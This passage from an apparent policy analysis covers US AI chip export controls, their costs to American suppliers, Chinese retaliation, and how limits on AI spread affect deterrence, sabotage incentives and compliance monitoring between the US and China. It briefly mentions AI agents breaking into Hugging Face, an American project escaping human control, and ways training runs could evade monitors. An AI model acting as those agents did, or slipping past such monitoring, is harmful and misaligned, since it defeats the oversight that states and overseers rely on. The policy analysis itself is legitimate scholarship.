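The best measurements come from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York of what happened to American companies when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. It covers 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. To estimate the effect on sales and jobs, it compares affected suppliers with American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

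In the 20 days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell 2.5% more than general market movements would predict. For the average supplier this was a loss of $857 million, and for all of them

$857 million × 156 ≈ $134 billion,

which the study gives as $130 billion. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, and operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks also lent these suppliers less and charged them more. Adding the fall in market value to the lost profit would count the same damage twice, since share prices reflect the profits investors expect.

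The suppliers did more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and began 60 to 68% fewer new ones in China. They may have feared that these customers would resell the goods to a company on a list or be added to one themselves. Over three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in allied countries.

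The listed Chinese companies adjusted better. They found new Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, and the foreign companies that already supplied them earned more. For ordinary industrial goods, then, other suppliers often made the sales that American companies were blocked from making.

The study might exaggerate the damage to revenue and jobs because the researchers excluded from those results 17 cases in which a supplier's shares had reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. They report that including these cases gives similar but less precise results.

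Applying the study to AI chips is riskier, because it covers sales to particular blacklisted companies and its company accounts end in 2022, before the rush to buy AI processors. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* links the 2.5% fall to the chip rule of October 2022, but the figure is an average over all 250 events. An index of American chip shares did fall 8% after that rule and 3% after the update a year later, and then recovered.

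### Whether lost sales reduce research

Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending, which is what critics of the controls worry about most. CSIS describes a possible "death spiral" in which lower sales leave less money for research and factories, products become less competitive, and sales fall again. A lot of revenue is potentially at risk. In 2022 China bought 31.4% of the world's chips, and American companies supplied 53.4% of those, so their Chinese sales were

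0.314 × 0.534 ≈ 17%

of the world market. Most of these were ordinary chips that the AI controls do not cover.

So far there is little sign of a spiral. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the affected suppliers' investment in buildings and equipment, and inferred that the controls had not much changed the suppliers' long-term prospects. This investment does not include research spending, but a company that expected to decline would probably cut both.

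*Decoupling Risks* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank ITIF, simulates American chip companies' revenue, research spending and jobs under four scenarios, including the loss of all Chinese sales and the loss of half. The size of the loss is assumed in each scenario, so the simulation can suggest how much research depends on Chinese customers but cannot show whether companies would find other buyers.

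The spiral is least plausible for Nvidia, whose charge for unsold H20s was only about a tenth of that quarter's sales. It is more plausible for the companies that make chip-making tools, because a few Chinese factories can account for a large part of their sales. Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, predicts that the controls "will cripple" American toolmakers (Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*). But American exports of these tools to China fell only about 8% at first, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023. CSIS suggests that Chinese factories made up for some of the lost trade by buying more of the older tools that were still allowed. Those purchases protect the toolmakers only while the rules permit them and Chinese competitors cannot make the same tools.

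### Lessons from the Cold War embargo

The United States has tried to withhold technology from a rival superpower before. From 1949 to 1994 it belonged to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal arrangement with Japan and most of its NATO allies. The members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for policy towards China, argues that growing lists, leaks and quarrels between allies weakened the embargo.

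The lists grew because almost any advanced product has some military use. In the 1970s Pentagon officials shifted focus from finished goods to the knowledge needed to make them, which covered far more of the civilian economy. The lists also grew after crises. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 using trucks from a factory with Western equipment, American politicians wanted to control industrial machinery they had considered harmless. Officials also had little to gain from removing anything. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

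Jake Sullivan promised to avoid this with a "small yard" of restricted technologies and a "high fence" around it. Since 2022 BIS has nevertheless extended its rules from processors to memory, more tools and rented computing time. Much of this expansion was a response to Nvidia, which kept designing chips that fell just under the limits. The restrictions have also loosened at times, as when the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of the H200. CoCom's restrictions varied too. During the détente of the 1970s its members granted thousands of exceptions a year, and one exception let an American company sell machines that probably helped the Soviet Union make its missiles more accurate.

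The embargo also leaked badly. By the early 1980s the KGB had about 1,000 agents working to obtain foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. But the official who ran the department's export controls had estimated in 1978 that controls contributed to a lead of only two to five years. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department with a stake in the answer. Historians are also unsure. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of the subject, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

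*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the Soviet lag to the Soviet economy, which was bad at using and improving the technology its spies obtained. Chinese companies are good at both. A smuggled server is therefore probably worth more to a Chinese developer than a smuggled machine tool was to a Soviet factory, and leaks of the same size would do more harm.

Allies broke the rules when they saw others doing so. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine at first refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Together with a Norwegian state company, it supplied machines that shaped quieter propellers for Soviet submarines. Washington tried to enforce its rules on allied companies, which caused further disputes.

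This lesson applies more to tools than to finished AI chips. Nvidia and AMD are American, so no ally can easily replace them, but the Netherlands and Japan have toolmakers of their own. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland. The Match Act would have the United States negotiate with allies first and then impose its controls on their companies anyway. Lawmakers originally planned to forbid ASML's engineers from servicing restricted machines in China. The version agreed in December would allow it, which may reduce the resentment, but ASML would still need American permission.

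### Rare earths and other retaliation

China has responded with its own restrictions. In May 2023 it banned the American memory maker Micron from certain infrastructure projects after what CSIS calls a dubious security review. CSIS thinks the ban likely contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. The ban can explain only a little of the fall, because the year ended about three months later and memory prices had slumped worldwide. From July 2023 China also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and later graphite, which is used in batteries.

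China's restrictions on rare earths proved far more powerful. These metals go into strong magnets for cars, industrial motors and weapons, and Triolo says every American missile guidance system contains such magnets. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It expanded the licensing system on 9 October, then suspended the expansion.

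Triolo's view that the licences were a response to American technology controls is only partly right, since China announced the April licences two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The October expansion is more closely linked to export controls, because it followed a BIS rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries majority-owned by listed companies. The United States later suspended that rule too.

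The cost of the limits is largely unmeasured. Triolo expects the United States to spend "hundreds of billions of dollars" over many years to replace some of the rare earths it gets from China, but this is a forecast from a critic of the controls. The spending would also help protect the United States if China cut off rare earths in a dispute unrelated to chips, as it could. The American armed forces are in the weakest position until other suppliers are ready. Triolo doubts that China will ever license exports for military use.

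The clearest harm so far is that the United States has less control over its own policy. By August 2025 Washington had again allowed sales of the H20 chip and chip-design software to China, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. If that account is right, China used rare earths to regain access to some of the technology that the controls were meant to withhold. It is also harder to convince allies that controls are essential to security if Washington will trade them away under pressure.

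### Policies to offset the losses

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. TSMC's subsidised factory in Arizona was producing advanced chips in volume by early 2025, and that October Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell processors made there. At the time, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. This was progress towards safer supply, the law's main purpose, but it did little to replace lost customers. Crosignani and colleagues recommend pairing export controls with measures that raise domestic demand for the restricted products. New American factories raise demand for chipmaking machines, but not for Nvidia's chips.

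China also subsidises its industry, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion chip fund, its third in a decade. Part of the American subsidy therefore only matches China's.

The Trump administration has tried to find new customers through the American AI Exports Program, now officially the American SI (for "Super Intelligence") Exports Program. It invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration (2026) reports that it received 78 applications. On 16 November 2026 the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM.

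American diplomats will present these packages to foreign governments and companies. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the chosen groups also get faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole package. Selection brings government support but not a contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. As of early December, no sales under the programme had been announced.

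Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil warned in June, in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), that the government might end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. The November choices do little to ease this worry, since Salesforce, one of the winners, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme would do more good if it helped a new supplier enter a market or won over a country that was about to choose Huawei.

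Faster licences may prove to be the most valuable benefit, partly because the government now requires licences in more cases. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the Commerce Department announced the 33 groups on the same day it released the rule on rented chips. Some of the countries that now need licences, such as Brazil and Malaysia, are natural customers for the packages.

Large deals can also happen outside the programme. In late November the United States agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Actual purchases may be smaller than the amount allowed.

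The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before a manufacturer could send them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, failed to get it into the annual defence bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang said the best chips should go to American companies, and Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill.

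The GAIN AI Act never became law, but its central idea of giving American customers first claim on chips survived in the terms for the H200, which bar sales to China from taking production capacity from those customers. Banks has since moved on to the AI Overwatch Act, which would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The two approaches have very different costs, because under first claim Nvidia could still sell China whatever Americans did not want, while under a ban it would have to find another buyer or make fewer chips.

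The export programme also conflicts with the GAIN AI Act when chips are scarce, because each processor in a package for Indonesia leaves one fewer for American data centres. The programme can then change who gets American chips, but it cannot increase the number Nvidia sells.

### Are blocked chips simply sold elsewhere?

Supporters of the controls say that demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so Nvidia can sell any chip it withholds from China to another buyer. Opponents say that the lost sales go to competitors and help fund them. They can point to the American satellite industry. After Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law calls it a mistake and warns that the three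 chip bills could repeat it.

A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose Nvidia can make K chips a year, buyers outside China want W at the current price, and Chinese buyers want B. Nvidia sells K chips or the total demand, whichever is smaller. A ban therefore costs it

min(K, W + B) − min(K, W)

sales. Let K be 10 million and B be 3 million. If W is also 10 million, the ban costs nothing. If W is 9 million, it costs 1 million sales, because 2 million of the Chinese orders would have gone unfilled anyway. Only if W is 7 million or less does Nvidia lose all 3 million.

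Export limits leave fewer bidders for Nvidia's chips, which may lower prices, so Nvidia can lose revenue even if it sells every chip. But the remaining customers, many of them American, would then pay less, so the United States loses less than Nvidia does.

The particular chip also has to be scarce. Nvidia could not resell its H20s at full value in 2025 because it had designed them for China and few others wanted them. An H200 suits customers anywhere, but it is two generations old, and a company building a new data centre may prefer to wait for something better. A Blackwell processor should be the easiest of the three to sell elsewhere.

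The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Nvidia has told Chinese buyers of its RTX PRO 5500 that it can supply only a small part of their orders, so supply is what limits sales of at least that card. The Qatar deal suggests there are large potential buyers elsewhere. But American officials approved sales of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records described in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). China let few of them in. If H200s did pile up in Hong Kong, they sat idle there instead of going to other customers. They may already have belonged to Chinese companies, which would explain why Nvidia did not redirect them.

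The licence terms are also hard to reconcile with the scarcity argument. They require that H200 sales to China take no capacity from American customers. Sellers can honestly meet that requirement only if Nvidia has spare capacity, and in that case a ban costs Nvidia sales.

Nvidia's next accounts will be a better test, because it stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China in November 2026. If it has to write off unsold H200s, as it did with H20s, it will have lost those sales. If it sells the chips elsewhere at a similar price, the supporters of controls are right about this product.

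That would settle only what the controls cost Nvidia. Huawei might gain even if Nvidia lost nothing. According to an opinion column in Townhall, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These figures are hard to reconcile with Jeffrey Kessler's much lower estimate for 2025. If they are roughly right, Huawei is growing fast, but they do not show why. A protected market may have given Huawei customers it previously lacked, or Huawei may have always been able to sell everything it made and grown because its factories improved.

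Even a company that cannot make more chips can charge more for them when its main competitor is absent. At Huawei's rate of shipment in early 2026, every extra $1,000 on the price would bring in

2 × 572,000 × $1,000 ≈ $1.1 billion

a year. That is useful money for research, but the state has already put far more into the industry, and money cannot buy Huawei the lithography machines that other countries refuse to sell. For now, a blocked Nvidia sale probably costs China more in computing power than it gives Huawei in revenue.

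Huawei's prices, waiting times and unsold stock would show whether this is changing. If Chinese customers wait months for its processors even when Nvidia is selling freely, production is limiting Huawei's sales, and Nvidia's absence can add little to them. If Huawei cuts prices or builds up stock whenever Nvidia returns, the two are competing for the same customers, and each ban increases Huawei's sales. It would also help to know whether Huawei's output rises after bans on Nvidia's chips or after its suppliers obtain better machines and more memory.

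Opponents of the limits have a stronger case in markets where the buyer already has an alternative. Huawei used to buy advanced phone chips from the American company Qualcomm, then developed its own with SMIC. CSIS warned that this could cost Qualcomm more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024. Companies that sell older chip-making tools to China may lose sales in the same way, because Chinese companies already make some of these tools.

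## How limits on spread affect deterrence between rivals

Even a limit on the spread of AI that costs little can make conflict more likely. It may change how many actors hold dangerous AI, how far one great power is ahead of another, and how well each can watch and reach the other's data centres. Some limits reduce the risk of conflict in one of these ways but increase it in another.

### The number of holders

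Suppose n states or groups have AI that could cause a catastrophe, and each has the same independent chance q of using it that way in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each holder of advanced AI independently has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a given year, the chance of at least one incident that year is about 3% with three holders and about 39% with fifty. Over ten years, those chances rise to about 26% and 99%.

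The 1% figure is invented, and real holders differ in how likely they are to attack. A group with a 10% yearly chance of attacking adds about as much risk as ten governments with a 1% chance each, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Keeping advanced AI from one reckless group may therefore reduce risk more than keeping it from several cautious governments. The holders' choices are also not independent, because one attack could provoke another or frighten the remaining holders into locking up their models.

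More holders also make it harder to deter governments that do respond to threats. If only the United States and China could carry out a certain cyberattack, an American victim would have one obvious suspect. With fifty holders there would be 49. MAIM also needs rivals to tell each other which projects they will not tolerate. Three states form three pairs, but fifty form

50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225.

Nonproliferation generally supports deterrence because it limits how many actors hold advanced AI. Better security for model weights, vetted access and a ban on publishing the most dangerous models all slow the growth in that number. Chip controls on China do much less to slow it, because China already has frontier developers and would hold advanced AI anyway. The controls may even increase the number of holders, if a shortage of compute is one reason Chinese developers publish their weights.

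### When sabotage looks worthwhile

The earlier calculation about MAIM concerned a leader deciding whether to continue with a project. Its rival has a different decision, whether to attack, and needs new symbols. Let s be the chance that sabotage works, p the chance that the leader will otherwise gain dominance, L the rival's loss if that happens, and C the expected cost of escalation. Sabotage looks worthwhile if

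s × p × L > C.

Take s = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 8. If p is 0.1, the left side is 5 and the rival holds back. If p is 0.2, the left side is 10 and the rival attacks. The change comes at

p = C ÷ (s × L) = 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16.

Denial can push one side past this threshold. Suppose the United States and China are evenly matched, and each thinks the other has a 15% chance of gaining dominance. American chip controls would then make American dominance more likely and Chinese dominance less likely.

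| State deciding whether to attack | p before controls | s × p × L | p after controls | s × p × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.15 | 7.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| China | 0.15 | 7.5 | 0.20 | 10 |

The chance that either country gains dominance has fallen from 30% to 25%. The United States is safer from Chinese dominance and has less reason to attack. But China, which held back when the two were evenly matched, now has a reason to attack.

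Deterrence depends on the value of p that Chinese leaders believe, so American claims about the size of the lead matter as well as American chips. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A few weeks later, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model, which is Chinese, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If Beijing believes Trump, his remark makes sabotage look slightly more attractive.

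Denial may also lower C. A country that cannot buy Taiwan's best chips loses less if a war destroys the factories that make them. And a country that buys few American chips has little to fear from a threat to cut off sales, so the United States has fewer mild ways to respond to an attack.

The formula describes a one-time decision, but a real government can wait. Waiting is usually sensible if the danger might pass. It is less sensible if the government expects p to rise while s falls, because the government may later be more frightened and less able to act. Harithas forecasts that the controls will matter more by 2030. If Chinese leaders share that forecast, it gives them a reason to act earlier. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* studies the race with a series of game-theory models and likewise finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes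 makes the race less stable.

None of this proves that the controls have brought an attack close. China's known responses over four years, which include subsidies, limits on rare earths and imports of smuggled chips, are what one would expect if Chinese leaders think p is low or C is very high. They are weaker evidence about covert sabotage, because it might go unnoticed.

### Whether a clear lead buys time for caution

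Supporters of denial can reply that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a model and keep its lead, but one that is two months ahead cannot. Anthropic, which wants Washington to close China's remaining routes to compute, argues that a strong American lead also offers the best chance of engaging China on safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

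Caution by the leader would also change the rival's calculation. Part of L is the harm China would suffer if an American project escaped human control. If careful testing lowers L from 100 to 70, a p of 0.2 gives

0.5 × 0.2 × 70 = 7,

which is less than 8, so China holds back after all.

However, a leader may not use its lead this way. Anthropic did keep Mythos Preview off general sale while it was ahead, though its nearest competitors were American. The US government has drawn a different conclusion from its lead. In the same September remarks, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop US progress because the US was leading. In November, Bessent described the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

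A leader that is being careful still has to convince its rival of that. From Beijing, an American company that spends six months on safety tests looks much like one that spends them secretly improving its model. The leader could prove that the company is running tests by accepting monitors, but it would give up some of the secrecy that protects its lead.

A very large lead might be stable for another reason. If p rose to 0.9, sabotage would stop being worthwhile only if its chance of success fell below

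8 ÷ (0.9 × 100) ≈ 0.09.

An American project that was far ahead and very well defended could meet this condition. But before it did, China would for a time be alarmed and still able to attack.

### Watching and reaching data centres

The size of frontier data centres helps deterrence, because neither side can easily hide them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. A rival could find a site like that by satellite and threaten it.

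Chip controls make part of the Chinese industry harder to watch. A Chinese developer renting a large cluster in Malaysia leaves records with an operator that American officials can question. If the November 2026 rule forces the developer to use many small clusters or smuggled chips, those records scatter or disappear. Location checks recover some of this information, but only for Washington and the manufacturer, and they give China no view of American projects. Hackers who stole the location data would also have a list of targets.

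Strong security for weights has a more complicated effect, because the isolated networks required at SL5 keep out both thieves and saboteurs who work through the network. Suppose China can choose between a cyberattack with s = 0.4 and C = 5, and a missile strike with s = 0.8 and C = 40. Its net gain from each is s × p × L − C, with L still at 100. Better security then lowers the cyberattack's chance of success to 0.1.

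| China's estimate of p | Cyberattack, ordinary security | Cyberattack, strong security | Missile strike | Best choice, ordinary security | Best choice, strong security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | −3.5 | −28 | Cyberattack | No attack |
| 0.60 | 19 | 1 | 8 | Cyberattack | Missile strike |

Strong security prevents the attack if China is only slightly worried, but if China is very worried, it leads China to launch a missile strike instead of a cyberattack. The numbers are again invented, but the pattern is a good reason to be careful about fortifying the projects that frighten a rival most. It is a weak argument against ordinary precautions such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, because these precautions hardly affect a rival's ability to interrupt a training run.

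Secrecy about a model's abilities creates a similar problem. Chinese officials could not test Mythos Preview themselves, as they could have with an open-weight model, so they had to rely on Anthropic's claims, AISI's published tests and whatever their spies learned. Independent tests therefore help deterrence as well as customers, because a government that can read the results is less likely to assume the model is more dangerous than it is.

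The table gives a rough judgement of each restriction when the United States imposes it alone.

| Restriction | Number of holders | Gap between the United States and China | What rivals can see | Effect on mutual deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | Little change | Wider | Less of China's compute | Probably less steady |
| Limits on chips in third countries | Slightly fewer | Wider | Fewer rental records, larger American sites at home | Mixed |
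| Location checks and inspections | Fewer buyers through smugglers | Slightly wider | More for Washington only | Slightly steadier |
| Security against theft and copying | Fewer | Wider | Less if whole projects become secret | Steadier up to about SL3, doubtful above |
| Vetted access | Fewer people able to misuse a model | Slightly wider | Less, unless outsiders publish tests | Steadier while it lasts |
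| Limits on open weights | Fewer, until another country publishes | Little change | Less | Slightly steadier, much more so if China joins |

### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

American analysts have begun to discuss sabotage as something the government should prepare for. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AGI) emerges. AGI is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human reasoning. Jacob Stokes, the lead author and a former White House official, said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese project.

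TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* gives the harshest account of his views. It quotes him as saying that a state could try to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs were the final and most dangerous option. TechRadar presents this as advice to Washington, but "the leading state" could mean either country, and at present it better describes the United States. Some of the bluntest press lines about bombing also seem to come from Stokes's remarks rather than the report.

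Stokes is right that the government should decide on a standard of evidence before a crisis. The estimate of p is the weakest part of any case for sabotage, and officials who first discuss it after an alarming intelligence report will be under pressure to act. Stokes's hope that cyberattacks would not provoke large-scale retaliation is less well founded, since American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack.

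Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called armed attacks on civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It emphasised how many CNAS staff have worked in government and warned that their ideas could become official policy. It also said the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat.

The editorial reveals little about Chinese plans, because a government planning its own sabotage might publish the same thing. It does show that state media treat threats against data centres as aggression, and as a reason to condemn American technology policy as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues hope rivals will come to see such threats as a normal part of a stable standoff, and the editorial is a small piece of evidence that this has not happened in China. It also shows that a think-tank report works badly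 as a warning, because readers in Beijing had to guess whether the report represented the American government.

### Data centres abroad

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Such an adversary need not believe that anyone is close to superintelligence. During Iran's war with the United States, TechRadar reports, Iranian missiles hit data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud company and knocked some American military capabilities offline.

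The location of a data centre affects both s and C. Iranian missiles can reach the Gulf states but not Virginia. China can reach both, but it might expect a milder American response to an attack on a building in Abu Dhabi than to one on American soil. Suppose this lowers C from 8 to 4. With s = 0.5, China would then attack even when p is only 0.1, because the left side is 5 and C is 4. But destroying one foreign site would do little to stop a company with larger clusters at home. If this lowers s to 0.3, the left side falls to 3 and China would again hold back.

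An overseas data centre is in most danger when it holds an essential part of a frontier training run. One that only runs models for customers is a less tempting target for a rival that fears dominance, though Iran's attacks on data centres show that it is still a target in an ordinary war. The Diffusion Rule's limits on overseas compute would have kept most large American training clusters at home. The deals with the UAE and Qatar are likely to move more American compute into the Gulf. They may be good for American sales and influence, but they also place valuable chips within easy range of Iran.

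### Trading chips for safeguards

Rivals could avoid some of these problems by accepting the same limits, and shared danger is one reason they might. In RAND's game models, rivals cooperate on nonproliferation under some conditions when the models include dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the most developed proposal to combine such cooperation with the supply of chips. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for importing countries and check that they complied. Belfield would build the system in phases, starting with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity. Records of ownership and random audits would follow, then security features on the chips. The system would use the supply of chips to enforce the agency's standards only in the last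 phase.

Belfield argues that suppliers could enforce this more easily than nuclear suppliers can. Each item on the international list of dual-use nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have one to three. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

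The agreement's effect on deterrence depends on whether China could qualify. If it could, the agreement would narrow the gap and let each side see more of the other's work, and both changes would lower p. If the standards were a way to keep China out, the agreement would still be a policy of denial, even with an international agency involved. American policy currently offers China no such bargain, because no Chinese developer can earn more chips by proving that its models are safe.

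Chips may also be a weaker reward now than when Belfield made his proposal. Beijing has since held up imports of the H200, and after the reversals over the H20 it might value a long-term guarantee more than another licence. But if Washington could not easily withdraw the guarantee, it could not easily use it to punish China for breaking the safety rules.

Belfield separately suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase. This order could be dangerous because an allied project that excluded China would look to Beijing very much like the kind of bid for dominance that China would be expected to sabotage under MAIM.

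*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of expert views from Perry World House, argues that traditional forms of arms control are poorly suited to AGI. It suggests alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. That separation would be hard to enforce through controls on chips, because chips serve both uses.

### Checking compliance

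Daley examines a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began and let monitors follow it. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical office would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. Each country would get a warning before the other made a large advance, and neither would have to stop developing AI.

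How fast the monitors have to work depends on the size of the cluster. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and H100s run at 40% of their peak speed. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 would take about ten months. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the larger cluster draws about 140 megawatts and would be difficult to hide. The quickest way to cheat is therefore probably to switch a known data centre from serving customers to an undeclared training run. Monitors would have to watch declared sites almost continuously, while they could search for hidden ones more slowly.

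An auditor can monitor a declared site by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, an idea Belfield takes from earlier research. If a chip does not reply in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Limits on research would be much harder to verify. Scher lists 28 possible methods, from rewards for whistleblowers to automated review of a developer's code, but considers a cluster of about eight H100s effectively undetectable. A cluster that size is enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. An agreement on large training runs could therefore be fairly reliable even if the same monitors could not find every forbidden experiment.

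Scher also describes useful precedents. The United States has stationed permanent inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever used this power. A right that governments consider too provocative to use has little value, so routine inspections would probably be more useful in an AI agreement than inspections on demand. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. A similar clause for AI would conflict with Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse data centres.

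Inspections also reveal secrets. Daley cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspectors to verify. Daley expects AI to make this problem worse. Better analytical tools would help monitors detect cheating, but would also let them infer more about training methods from the same records. Governments would respond by releasing less, and critics at home would then say the agreement could not be verified.

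He adds that early warning helps the follower catch up, so a confident leader may refuse to join. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that a clear American lead would make it easier to engage China on safety. Both sides have the most to gain from an agreement when neither is sure who will win. A wider gap may make China keener to negotiate, but it also gives Washington less reason to accept the monitoring an agreement would need.

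### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States arranged a formal dialogue on AI governance around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, argued that AI risks in areas such as cyber operations and biology cross borders and belong on the agenda of high-level meetings. The governments' shared concern about misuse is close to the concern behind nonproliferation as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

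In September Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of these talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). A few days later Trump and Xi met in Washington. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and said the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

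An incident channel could help even without any limit on AI. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have taken the attack for an American operation, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. The explanation would help only if Beijing believed it, which is more likely if officials on both sides already talk regularly. In mid-November the channel was still not working, and the two countries relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

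Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording is broader than Bessent's and commits China to less.

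Even if it were put in writing, the understanding would not settle much about sabotage. A covert cyberattack on a training run may not count as a major military operation, and a human would probably approve it anyway. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

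The two countries have made a little more progress on military matters. Chinese and US officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and in Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan on strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The plan could include a promise not to attack each other's data centres, as Mazarr has suggested, but neither government has announced that it will.

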